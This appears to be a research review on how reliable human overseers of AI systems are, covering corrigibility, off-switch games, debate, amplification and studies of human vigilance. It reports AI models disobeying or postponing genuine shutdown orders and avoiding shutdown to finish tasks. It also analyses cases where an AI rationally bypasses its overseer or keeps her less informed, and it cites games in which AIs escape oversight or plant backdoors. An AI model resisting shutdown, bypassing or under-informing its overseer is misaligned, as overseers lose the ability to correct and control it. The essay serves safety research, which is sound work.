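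The overseer's miss rate can be much higher than δ, because δ is missed stops as a share of all decisions. If the AI needs stopping once in 1,000 decisions, an overseer who misses 10% of the needed stops has a δ of 1 in 10,000. If it needs stopping once in ten, she can miss only 0.1% of them for the same δ. A better-behaved AI can therefore have a less reliable overseer without raising δ, unless she becomes less likely to notice dangers as they become rarer.

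Disobedience adds to δ, and researchers have begun to measure it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserts an order to stop into the record of a half-finished task and records what the AI does next. The AI can check the order's digital signature to tell whether it is genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models disobeyed 0.8% of orders on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers, and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. On the command-line tasks, the rates ranged from zero for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the disobedient responses came after the AI had checked the signature and found it genuine.

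At the 3.6% rate, disobedience would matter less than the errors of the overseer who misses 10% of needed stops. Together, they would prevent about 13% of needed stops, which raises δ from 1 to about 1.3 in 10,000 and lowers the bound from −100 to about −132. But these tests used ordinary programming work in which stopping had little consequence. An AI pursuing a harmful goal might disobey most often when it was most important to stop it.

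### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to secure obedience by giving the AI five objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The AI maximizes a weighted sum of its scores, with weights large enough that success on the lower objectives can't make up for failing to wait. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the top objective and acting without permission scores −1, a difference of 146 points after weighting. Acting can't gain anything on the off switch, because waiting already earns the maximum score there. It could gain at most 84 points on truthfulness, 41 on keeping options open and 20 on the task. The total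 is 145, one point less than the loss from not waiting, so the AI waits.

This calculation doesn't include the human's answer, so the AI waits whether she is nearly always right, decides by coin toss, or is always wrong. Nayebi notes that this result also holds whatever the human and the AI each know. Her answer takes effect automatically in this game, so an AI that waits also obeys. In the original off-switch game, the AI stops waiting once the human's error rate passes a limit.

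But deferring to an overseer doesn't improve her decisions. If a proposed action is worth −10 and she approves everything, a perfectly corrigible AI will ask, get permission and do the damage. Conversely, an AI that bypasses her and takes an action worth 10 does good without being corrigible. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent (Proposition 2), because benefit depends on whether the decision is right and not only on who makes it. To guarantee that the outcome is at least neutral, Nayebi has to assume, as Carey and Everitt do, that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown, but this too secures only obedience. The original goal still has to ensure that the human is informed and that shutdown is harmless.

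In practice, an AI would learn the five objectives imperfectly. Nayebi shows that in a single round the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the size of the learning errors. If B is the most the task can gain or lose, the expected benefit is at least −B times that probability. This bound has the same form as −δD, but it counts only the AI's failures and assumes the human never fails.

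The corresponding guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. As stated, it requires the lowest expected task value in any round to be at least B, which is also the most any round can be worth, and even then it leaves no margin for error.

The truthfulness objective doesn't make the overseer vigilant either. It penalizes only false statements, so an AI that says nothing satisfies it completely. The AI may have a reason to tell her more if that helps it do the task well, but doing the task well is its lowest priority.

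### When a rational overseer knows too little

An AI may bypass even a perfectly rational overseer if it has no separate reason to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI that wants exactly what the human wants, when each can see something the other can't.

In one of their examples, the AI has written code to delete some files from the human's computer. Her operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely. Only the AI can see the type of code. It can run the code at once, ask her, or do nothing. Not running it is worth 0, and running it is worth:

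| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human knows only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, and the AI always asks before running the code. If the number starts with 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses and the payoff is 0. If it starts with 2, she approves and the payoff is 3. The number starts with 2 a third of the time, so the expected payoff is 1. No other plan does better, so the AI has reason to ask every time.

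Now suppose she knows the full version number. If the AI still always asks, she refuses on 1.0, where the two types of code average −2, and approves on the others. The expected payoff rises to 7/6. The AI can do better by running type A code without asking and asking only about type B. Her answers stay the same, but type A code now runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 1. This raises the expected payoff to 8/6, so giving her more information has led the AI to defer to her less.

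She makes no mistakes. Refusing on version 1.0 is rational, and vigilance requires it, because she can't see which type of code she is blocking. Nayebi's AI would always ask, giving up 1/6 in this game to leave every decision to her.

The AI could do better by telling her the type of code. She would then approve exactly the combinations worth running, for an expected payoff of 10/6. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always waits. Partial communication doesn't guarantee this. An earlier version of the paper, *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), constructs games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes its best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting.

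Much of this happens because the human can learn from the AI's asking, as in the warehouse example. But similar results hold when she draws no such inference. Giving her more information can also lower the expected payoff, so an AI that serves her might have reason to keep her less informed. Garber and colleagues do not settle how often such cases arise in real life. They also warn that a model's payoffs may not capture everything a person values, so an AI that bypasses her to maximize those payoffs may not be serving her.

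### Limiting the duty to shut down

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an AI should have to shut down on request, and not try to prevent such requests, only in circumstances that its designers specify. In other circumstances, it would pursue its goals competently. Thorstad concentrates on cases where the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad also drops the usual rule that an AI must not bring about its own shutdown, since it might be good for an AI on course for catastrophe to encourage people to stop it.

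This narrower problem may be easier to solve. Thorstad disputes the argument that an AI with almost any goal will resist shutdown, pointing out that an AI may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that a catastrophe would set back many of them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an AI that prefers what would happen if it kept running will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that nobody has yet asked this AI to stop. A dog may want to eat something it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence of danger, which an AI that cared about people would take into account.

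The strength of that evidence depends on how often the overseer stops harmless plans. Suppose the AI thinks its plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the overseer would stop 90% of catastrophic plans and 1% of harmless ones. After she says stop, the chance of catastrophe is only about 1 in 11,000. If she stopped 0.01% of harmless plans instead, it would be about 1 in 110. An AI that obeys because a stop is evidence of danger will have less reason to listen to an overseer who often raises false alarms.

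Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence of resistance too weak to support fears of catastrophe. In one study, the three most capable of thirteen models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time to finish a list of maths problems. But nothing harmful was at stake, and in a follow-up test, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told how to shut themselves down. Later tests by Biyani and colleagues weaken this argument somewhat, since some models carried on after confirming that a clear order was genuine, though these tests didn't involve a catastrophe either.

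A harder question for Thorstad's proposal is who decides whether the specified circumstances hold. If the AI decides, faulty values or beliefs may lead it to conclude that its plan is harmless and that it has no duty to stop. Designers want deference partly because they can't verify its values. If the overseer decides, she has to be vigilant after all, but only for catastrophes. Designers could instead list ordinary situations in which the AI may finish what it is doing, such as landing an aircraft, and require it to obey in all others. They would then have to foresee the exceptions, but neither the AI nor the overseer would have to recognize a catastrophe for the duty to apply.

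Some ways of preventing resistance make an AI less useful, which is one reason to narrow the duty. Thorstad discusses a method that trains AI systems to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, and to choose at random between the available lengths. Such a system won't resist shutdown to gain time, but it also performs worse when extra time would help. If it could collect 100 coins by delaying shutdown and one coin otherwise, it would delay only half the time and collect about 50 on average. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and argues that developers should establish how likely dangerous resistance is before they decide to accept the tax.

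### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping an AI whenever the overseer is in doubt is safe only if stopping does no harm. Carey and Everitt mention an AI that runs an electricity network and may be dangerous to switch off abruptly. Such an AI may fail their caution condition. If it does, the proof shows only that the outcome is no worse on average than shutting down, and shutting down could be very bad.

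Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of this AI's decisions are worth 10, the other one is worth −10,000, and an abrupt shutdown is worth −500. Without an overseer, each decision is worth about 0 on average. An overseer who catches every dangerous decision and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones raises the average to 4.4. If she wrongly stops 2%, the average falls to −0.7, and the network would be slightly better off without her. Even an overseer who catches every dangerous decision does more harm than good if she wrongly stops more than about 1.9% of the good ones.

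Outsiders can also cause false stops. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid fake shutdown orders in files that the models read while working, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen, which often ignored genuine orders, ignored all 32 fake ones. An AI that obeys any order to stop would let an attacker cause the blackout.

The less harm a shutdown does, the less the overseer has to get right. If the network's AI could hand over to human operators with a loss of 5 instead of 500, an overseer who wrongly stopped 10% of good decisions would still raise the average to about 8.5. Carey and Everitt suggest that an advanced AI should ideally end its influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. But Soares and colleagues say that safe shutdown is itself difficult to define, and a careful handover gives the AI a legitimate reason not to stop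 at once. In one test by Biyani and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown order was genuine and then postponed it, explaining that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". The researchers counted this as disobedience. An AI that runs a power grid might be right to finish a step before stopping, and the overseer would have to judge whether the delay was necessary.

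## The view that a weak overseer can be helped to judge well

An overseer who can't tell on her own whether an AI has a good reason to postpone a shutdown may be able to tell with help. Christiano, Irving and other researchers have proposed that colleagues, other AI systems or even the AI under supervision could provide that help. Their schemes require less of any one person than vigilance does, but that person still has to answer some kind of question correctly. The schemes also handle random mistakes much better than mistakes that everyone makes in the same cases.

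### Starting close enough

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses the word more broadly than Soares and colleagues do. A corrigible AI in his sense helps its overseer find out whether she built the right system, correct it, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. It acts on what she wants now, so it turns off when she presses the off button.

Christiano claims that such an AI doesn't have to be exactly right at the start. Even with only a rough idea of the overseer's preferences, it can tell that she would want it to understand them better, so it will help her correct it and will try to build successors that serve her more accurately. He calls this a broad "basin of attraction", in which systems that begin close enough to correctable become more so over time. An AI that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with her has no such margin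 for error, because a slight difference between its goals and hers would make them adversaries.

The overseer has to object when the AI misleads her or resists correction, and the AI has to be able to predict that she will. Christiano expects this to be fairly easy, since predicting whether a plan would mislead someone takes less skill than inventing the plan. He grants that his argument is informal, and that an AI that has learned to be corrigible could still fail if the learning is unreliable.

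An overseer can make plenty of mistakes under this scheme if she removes flaws faster than she adds them. Suppose a system starts with 100 flaws, and in each round she fixes 30% of those that remain but introduces three new ones. The total falls to about 13 after ten rounds and eventually settles at 10. But if she would never recognize 20 of the original flaws as flaws, they remain after every round, and the total settles at 30.

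Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, objects that some of the flaws may lie in the overseer's own values. She may give too much weight to the ideology of her time, or prefer advisers who confirm what she already thinks. She may also be too careless in new and dangerous situations, such as when she must decide how to modify her own mind or how to treat messages that an AI has optimized to persuade her. A corrigible AI would help her make these mistakes.

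Dai argues that showing the arrangement is safe also requires a basin of attraction around people's true values, so that an overseer and an AI who start with distorted values end up with the right ones. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start out only roughly right, and corrigibility loses much of its advantage. One commenter replied that a corrigible AI at least avoids making its first guess about values permanent. Dai answered that an overseer who is unwilling to question her beliefs might make them permanent herself.

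The objection has little force when an overseer is deciding whether an agent may rename some files, because she will soon find out if she was wrong, but it is much stronger for irreversible decisions that nobody has faced before. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* raises a related difficulty. It treats the basin as an abstract picture of how engineers test a design, understand its problems and fix them. If the AI's situation changes greatly, people may no longer understand the problems well enough to fix them.

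### Asking more than one person

A simple way to make up for one person's mistakes is to ask several people. Suppose five overseers vote on each request, and each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them err, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

Christiano calls this kind of improvement reliability amplification. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines a group of copies of himself. If each copy has an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million, the others can restrain that copy, and the group might fail on only one day in a billion. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the project, it will persuade every copy who reads it.

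Suppose, then, that half of each overseer's errors come from cases that mislead everyone. Those cases make up 5% of the total, and the vote always goes wrong in them. In the remaining 95%, each overseer errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which adds only 0.13 percentage points. The majority is now wrong about 5.1% of the time, six times as often as before, although no member of the committee has become less accurate. Adding members hardly helps:

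| Size of committee | Wrong majority, all errors independent | Wrong majority, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Letting any one of the five stop an action doesn't get below the 5% floor either. If all errors are independent, this stricter rule cuts missed stops to 0.001% but blocks 41% of good actions. If half of the errors are shared, missed stops remain at 5%, and the committee still blocks about 28% of good actions.

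Shared errors are also the ones an AI can exploit. It can't predict a random lapse of attention, but it may learn which proposals mislead everyone. Suppose each way of presenting a harmful action has an independent 5% chance of misleading the whole committee. An AI that can predict the committee's reaction and choose from 20 presentations has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. Training that rewards approval can have the same effect even if the AI doesn't intend it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), on using AI agents for safety research, argues that optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

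According to the same work, AI systems with the same weights, data and training may produce more correlated outputs than people would. Five copies of one model used as reviewers could therefore share more errors than five people would, and be worth little more than one copy.

Giving reviewers different information should help more than adding reviewers. Grigorev saw a plausible remark and no sign that the state file had changed. Five engineers who had seen only that might well all have let the destroy command run. An engineer who opened the state file would have had a better chance of catching the mistake.

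### Dividing the question

Christiano's remedy for shared errors, which he calls security amplification, is to keep anyone from having to consider a misleading argument as a whole. A group splits a hard question into simpler ones, splits those again, and gives each person a small piece. If the question is whether some event helped cause the Great Depression, for instance, one person might only have to find out when the event happened. The pieces are safe if every argument that could mislead a person is more complex than they are.

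The overseer then has to be reliable only on simple questions. Christiano thinks researchers could test this by checking whether 100 million random questions include one that would make a careful person stop cooperating. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100 million questions have this effect. But a system that asked people ten billion random questions might still ask up to about 300 that have it.

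Dividing a question into smaller ones also creates more chances for ordinary errors to spoil the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 small answers, each wrong 0.1% of the time, and any wrong answer spoils it, the conclusion is wrong 63% of the time. Having three people vote on each answer would cut that to about 0.3% if their errors were independent, but would leave it at 63% if they all made the same errors. Voting also requires people to recognize good answers other than their own. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, three people may well give three different answers, and someone still has to choose among them.

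Some abilities are lost when a task is split into small pieces. Christiano gives the example of translation, which suffers if nobody may look at a whole sentence. Dai argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that judgement about people suffers too, because an overseer who sees only small pieces is overly literal and lacks the common sense to work out what a user wants or needs and to balance the two. Christiano answers that the system can learn to consult outside sources, including human experts.

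A group could go wrong even if each member is sensible. One person might reasonably ask what the user wants, and another might reasonably ask which action best satisfies those wants. Together, these questions create something like the inferring robot of Milli and colleagues, which acts on its own estimate of a person's values and may override her. Christiano concludes that the people involved would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause this problem, and he expects that to require more theoretical work.

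### Debate between AI systems

Another way to help an overseer is to give her an AI critic. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. A person then judges which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The scheme assumes that a false argument is easier to expose than to sustain, so that the best way to win is to be honest.

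In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on an outside library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the live system uses. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

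The judge therefore has to be right only about the narrow question that ends the debate. A debate follows a single line of argument, so her errors don't accumulate as they do when people answer every piece of a larger question. If she errs at random on 10% of final questions, a debater who deserves to win still wins 90% of the time. Training favors honesty at any random error rate below 50%, although it takes longer as the rate rises. But the debaters influence which question comes last. If a dishonest debater can steer toward a kind of question that the judge gets wrong 60% of the time, training will reward dishonesty, however accurate she is on average.

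### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win when the judge makes no mistakes. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the claim is false, but finding the factors would take an impractical amount of computing. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the honest debater picks the wrong range, the judge correctly finds that it contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins. If one of ten subclaims is false in each of six rounds, an honest debater who guesses will find the flaw in one debate in a million.

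Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the critic has to do. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can locate the flaw, the estimator can give each of ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false, and the prover gains very little by disputing any of them. They prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover, on average, with effort comparable to the prover's. (A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem.)

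The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities of its parts would change its conclusion. The guarantee that the honest prover can win therefore covers only stable arguments, which lack this sensitivity. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if errors that affect each part at most a fraction ε of the time change the conclusion at most ρ × ε of the time, even if the errors are correlated.

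For the claim that most studies find a drug effective, ρ is 4 if two thirds of them do, so a 2% error rate on individual studies changes the conclusion at most 8% of the time. For a proof with ten steps that must all be correct, ρ is 10, so the same error rate changes the conclusion at most 20% of the time. Errors compound when the parts have parts of their own. With three levels and a ρ of 4 at each, errors can grow 64-fold, so the answers at the bottom must be wrong less than about 0.08% of the time to keep the conclusion's error rate below 5% in the worst case.

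When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. An overseer who relied on the protocol to approve actions would therefore wrongly stop more of them, but would not wrongly approve more. This protection depends on the theorem's assumption that the human judge is always right about the final question. If everyone shares a false belief about that question, the winning answer will reflect it.

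Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) describes an early attempt to train AI systems by prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages of text and a stronger AI model in place of the human judge. The training went badly, with the debaters learning to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches. But both debaters began as models with only a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about how today's much larger models would behave.

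### What the UK safety case assumes about mistaken judges

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. Its example is a hypothetical AI that does research in an offline data centre. The AI works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a report, and then its operators reset the data centre.

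Buhl and colleagues distinguish judges' random mistakes from their systematic ones. They expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as a tendency to accept claims that appeal to people's biases or emotions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) similarly treats the human as a noisy source of answers. A system can overcome the noise by asking enough times, but it must also be robust to questions that people consistently get wrong.

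Random errors cancel out only because training averages over many judgements. An overseer who approves a single irreversible action makes only one judgement, so a random error does as much damage as a systematic one.

A developer would have to show that people's systematic errors stay within some limit, and that the AI model that imitates their judgements during training doesn't add too many of its own. Trial debates could provide evidence, especially in mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. But success there might not carry over to questions without checkable answers. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the systematic error rate has to be, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish. Among other things, they suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

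Buhl and colleagues also limit the argument to settings where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. Debate training is supposed to keep the AI's error rate below some level, and the developer then has to show that serious sabotage would take more errors than the AI is likely to make. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions between resets, and sabotage requires at least 20 bad ones. If 1% of its actions are bad, independently of one another, the chance of reaching 20 is about 0.3%, but at 2% it is just over half. A modest underestimate of the error rate could therefore ruin the argument, and so could an AI that coordinates its errors. Buhl and colleagues say that the case is not strong with current techniques.

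According to a review of work up to 2024, debate made judges more accurate in experiments where the debaters had information that the judges lacked. The benefit had not carried over to experiments where this advantage was small or absent. It is therefore unclear whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, as would be the case for a person judging a much more capable AI.

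### How oversight fails as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much more capable an AI can be before a weaker overseer loses control of it. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent using the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below another should win about one game in eleven. They then fitted lines showing how these ratings rise with general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

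From these lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the AI were 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden traitor among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

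The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The estimates fall further for larger gaps, and debate levels off at about 50%. In debate's favour, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

These figures are rough guides at best. No people took part, the researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and the percentages come from the fitted lines, not from games between opponents exactly 400 points apart. In the code games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers won barely more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers did better because they produced more backdoors that worked, not because their working backdoors were harder to detect.

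The estimates already include help from intermediate AI systems. Engels and colleagues assume that a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which, if the oversight succeeds, becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They choose the number of steps that gives the best chance of success. A person could start the chain by overseeing only the weakest AI, but every later step has to work too. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or shrink.

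## Do people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake?

Even with help from colleagues or AI systems, a person has to make some decisions herself, so it matters whether she makes fewer mistakes when a mistake would do more harm. The noisily rational overseer does by definition, so she almost never approves a catastrophe. If real people err as often on grave matters as on trivial ones, the expected damage from a bad proposal grows in proportion to the harm it would do, and the overseer has to come much closer to the standards of Kosoy or of Carey and Everitt. Psychologists, economists and safety engineers have studied for decades how stakes affect mistakes in people working without AI.

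### A month's income for a correct answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi short problems that most people get wrong. Some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer, while others could earn $130, more than the median participant's monthly income.

The problems tested four well-known biases: forgetting how rare something is (base-rate neglect), letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it (anchoring), overlooking evidence that could disprove a rule, and settling for the first answer that comes to mind. In one base-rate problem, 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women, so a woman who tests positive has only about a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Only 11% of answers to problems worded like this were close to correct. An overseer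 faces the same kind of calculation when a warning appears about a command that is nearly always safe.

With the larger bonus, students spent about 39% longer on each problem, but their answers improved significantly only on the test of hasty thinking, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the tasks. Experimental economists and Harvard students had told Enke and colleagues beforehand that they expected performance to rise by about a quarter.

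These results are very far from what noisy rationality predicts. In one problem, students had to enforce a minimum drinking age by choosing which of four people in a bar to check. With the small bonus, 41% got it wrong, and with a bonus a hundred times larger, about 38% did. If we treat this as a choice between a right and a wrong answer, a noisily rational person who erred 41% of the time for the small bonus would err less than once in a quadrillion attempts for the large one.

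Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a hasty answer but doesn't help them find the right way to look at a problem. The wording of the problem affected accuracy far more than the money at stake. People answered correctly 57% of the time when the problem was about drinking ages, but only 14% of the time when it was an abstract puzzle about coloured and numbered cards. So how an agent presents a request could affect an overseer's judgement more than a reminder that the decision is important.

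The experiment probably understates how much being careful helps outside a laboratory. The students had only the puzzle to work from, whereas an overseer who is worried about a command can open a file, run a test or ask a colleague. Enke and colleagues also point out that higher stakes often bring behaviour in strategic games closer to what game theory predicts.

But an overseer will only take these extra steps if she realizes that something may be wrong. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009), describes the case of an 82-year-old woman who received radiation therapy in 1992. Her physician ended the session after failing to insert a radioactive source into one of five catheters. The physician and three technologists knew that a radiation alarm was flashing, but they assumed the monitor was faulty, reset it and sent her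 back to her nursing home without using their portable meter. The source remained in her body for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the Commission's medical consultant found that the radiation had probably contributed to her death. The staff had the training and equipment to prevent this, and they were responsible for a patient's life, but they didn't believe anything was wrong.

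### Rare dangers are easier to miss

An overseer may be right to approve nearly every request, because most agents rarely propose anything harmful. But people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

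People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. This threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, so people missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell a target from everything else showed no reliable change. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable difference from novices. The average shift may be somewhat too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

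The effect also occurs in real clinics. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases of breast cancer and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than they did when the same cases appeared in a set where cancer was common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners, although typical rates are lower.

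Wolfe's figures help to estimate δ in the bound −δD, where δ is the share of all decisions in which a needed stop doesn't happen. If half of an agent's proposals are harmful and the overseer misses 7% of them, δ is 3.5%. If 1% are harmful and she misses 30%, δ is 0.3%. A better-behaved agent therefore still leads to fewer missed stops overall. But a company that tested her on a list where half of the commands were harmful would expect her to miss only 7% of the better-behaved agent's harmful proposals. It would then expect a δ of 0.07%, less than a quarter of the true figure.

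Part of this shift is sensible. When harmful actions are rare, a suspicious sign is more likely to be a false alarm, so even a rational overseer would want stronger evidence before stopping the agent, unless the possible harm was large enough to offset its rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) describes experiments that varied how rare targets were and how much people earned for finding them. People found more of the rare targets when these earned a higher reward than the common ones, but even then, rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Stakes seem to help more in this kind of task than in the Nairobi puzzles, but people still don't give them full weight.

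Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback. An overseer of a software agent gets similar feedback each time she approves a command and nothing breaks, and each success may make her a little less willing to stop the next command.

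Whole organizations can drift in this way. Kelly and Boring reprint an article by the engineer Sharon Beder about the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986. Seals in the shuttle's boosters had shown damage after three of five flights in 1984 and eight of nine in 1985. Managers knew that lives depended on the seals, but they came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk because the flights had succeeded.

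Researchers have had limited success in getting people to miss fewer rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one increased the detection of rare targets: inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting known cancers among the images was no better than having a second person read them. A company can measure an overseer's missed-stop rate by planting destructive commands in her queue, but it shouldn't count on this to lower the rate much.

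Changing what reaches the overseer may work better. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and an automatic filter sends her only the most suspicious 2%, including all the harmful ones. One in 20 of the requests she sees is then harmful, so she has more reason to expect trouble. However, she can't catch anything the filter misses. It's also uncertain how people behave when dangers are extremely rare, because most experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of images. The figure in real breast screening is 0.3% to 0.4%, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

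### Attention declines during a long watch

An overseer may also get worse during a shift. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch or listen for occasional brief signals, and they detected fewer as time went on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. In a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, people's ability to distinguish signals from other events fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardized scale, conventionally a medium to large effect. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* notes that the decline usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

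Researchers disagree about why detection declines. People may become less able to recognize a signal, demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop paying attention for a while. When false alarms are already close to zero, the usual statistics can't easily separate these explanations. Klein and Feltmate think some, but not all, of the measured loss of ability is an artifact of this problem.

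Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. So an overseer may gain more from a break than from being told that her job is important. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) describes an experiment in which the ability to detect signals fell by 1.09 standardized units over 18 minutes without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Feedback can also make people miss rare targets, but the feedback found to do so followed every decision, whereas the feedback in this experiment was periodic. Occasional summaries may help people stay alert without constantly reminding them how rarely anything goes wrong, though there is little evidence yet on how summaries affect searches for rare targets.

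These results apply best to a person who watches an agent work and must notice a brief sign of trouble. A permission request normally stays on the screen until she answers it, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline for signals that remain in view. She may still tire of answering requests, but the 0.71 figure is a poor estimate of how much worse her answers will get.

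### Error rates in nuclear plants

Safety engineers estimate the actual probabilities of human error using methods from a field called human reliability analysis. One method, SPAR-H, starts from an error probability of 0.1% for carrying out an action and 1% for diagnosing a situation, which is closer to an overseer's job. Yang and Park (2026) use the 0.1% figure in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. SPAR-H then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as training and time pressure, doubling them for high stress and multiplying them by five for extreme stress. It therefore predicts more errors in an emergency, when the stakes are often highest, whereas noisy rationality implies fewer.

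The 1% figure is similar to the failure rate in one set of requalification examinations, where nuclear plant operators in the United States failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks on simulators, or about 1.1%. The operators knew they were being examined, and they might do better or worse in a real accident.

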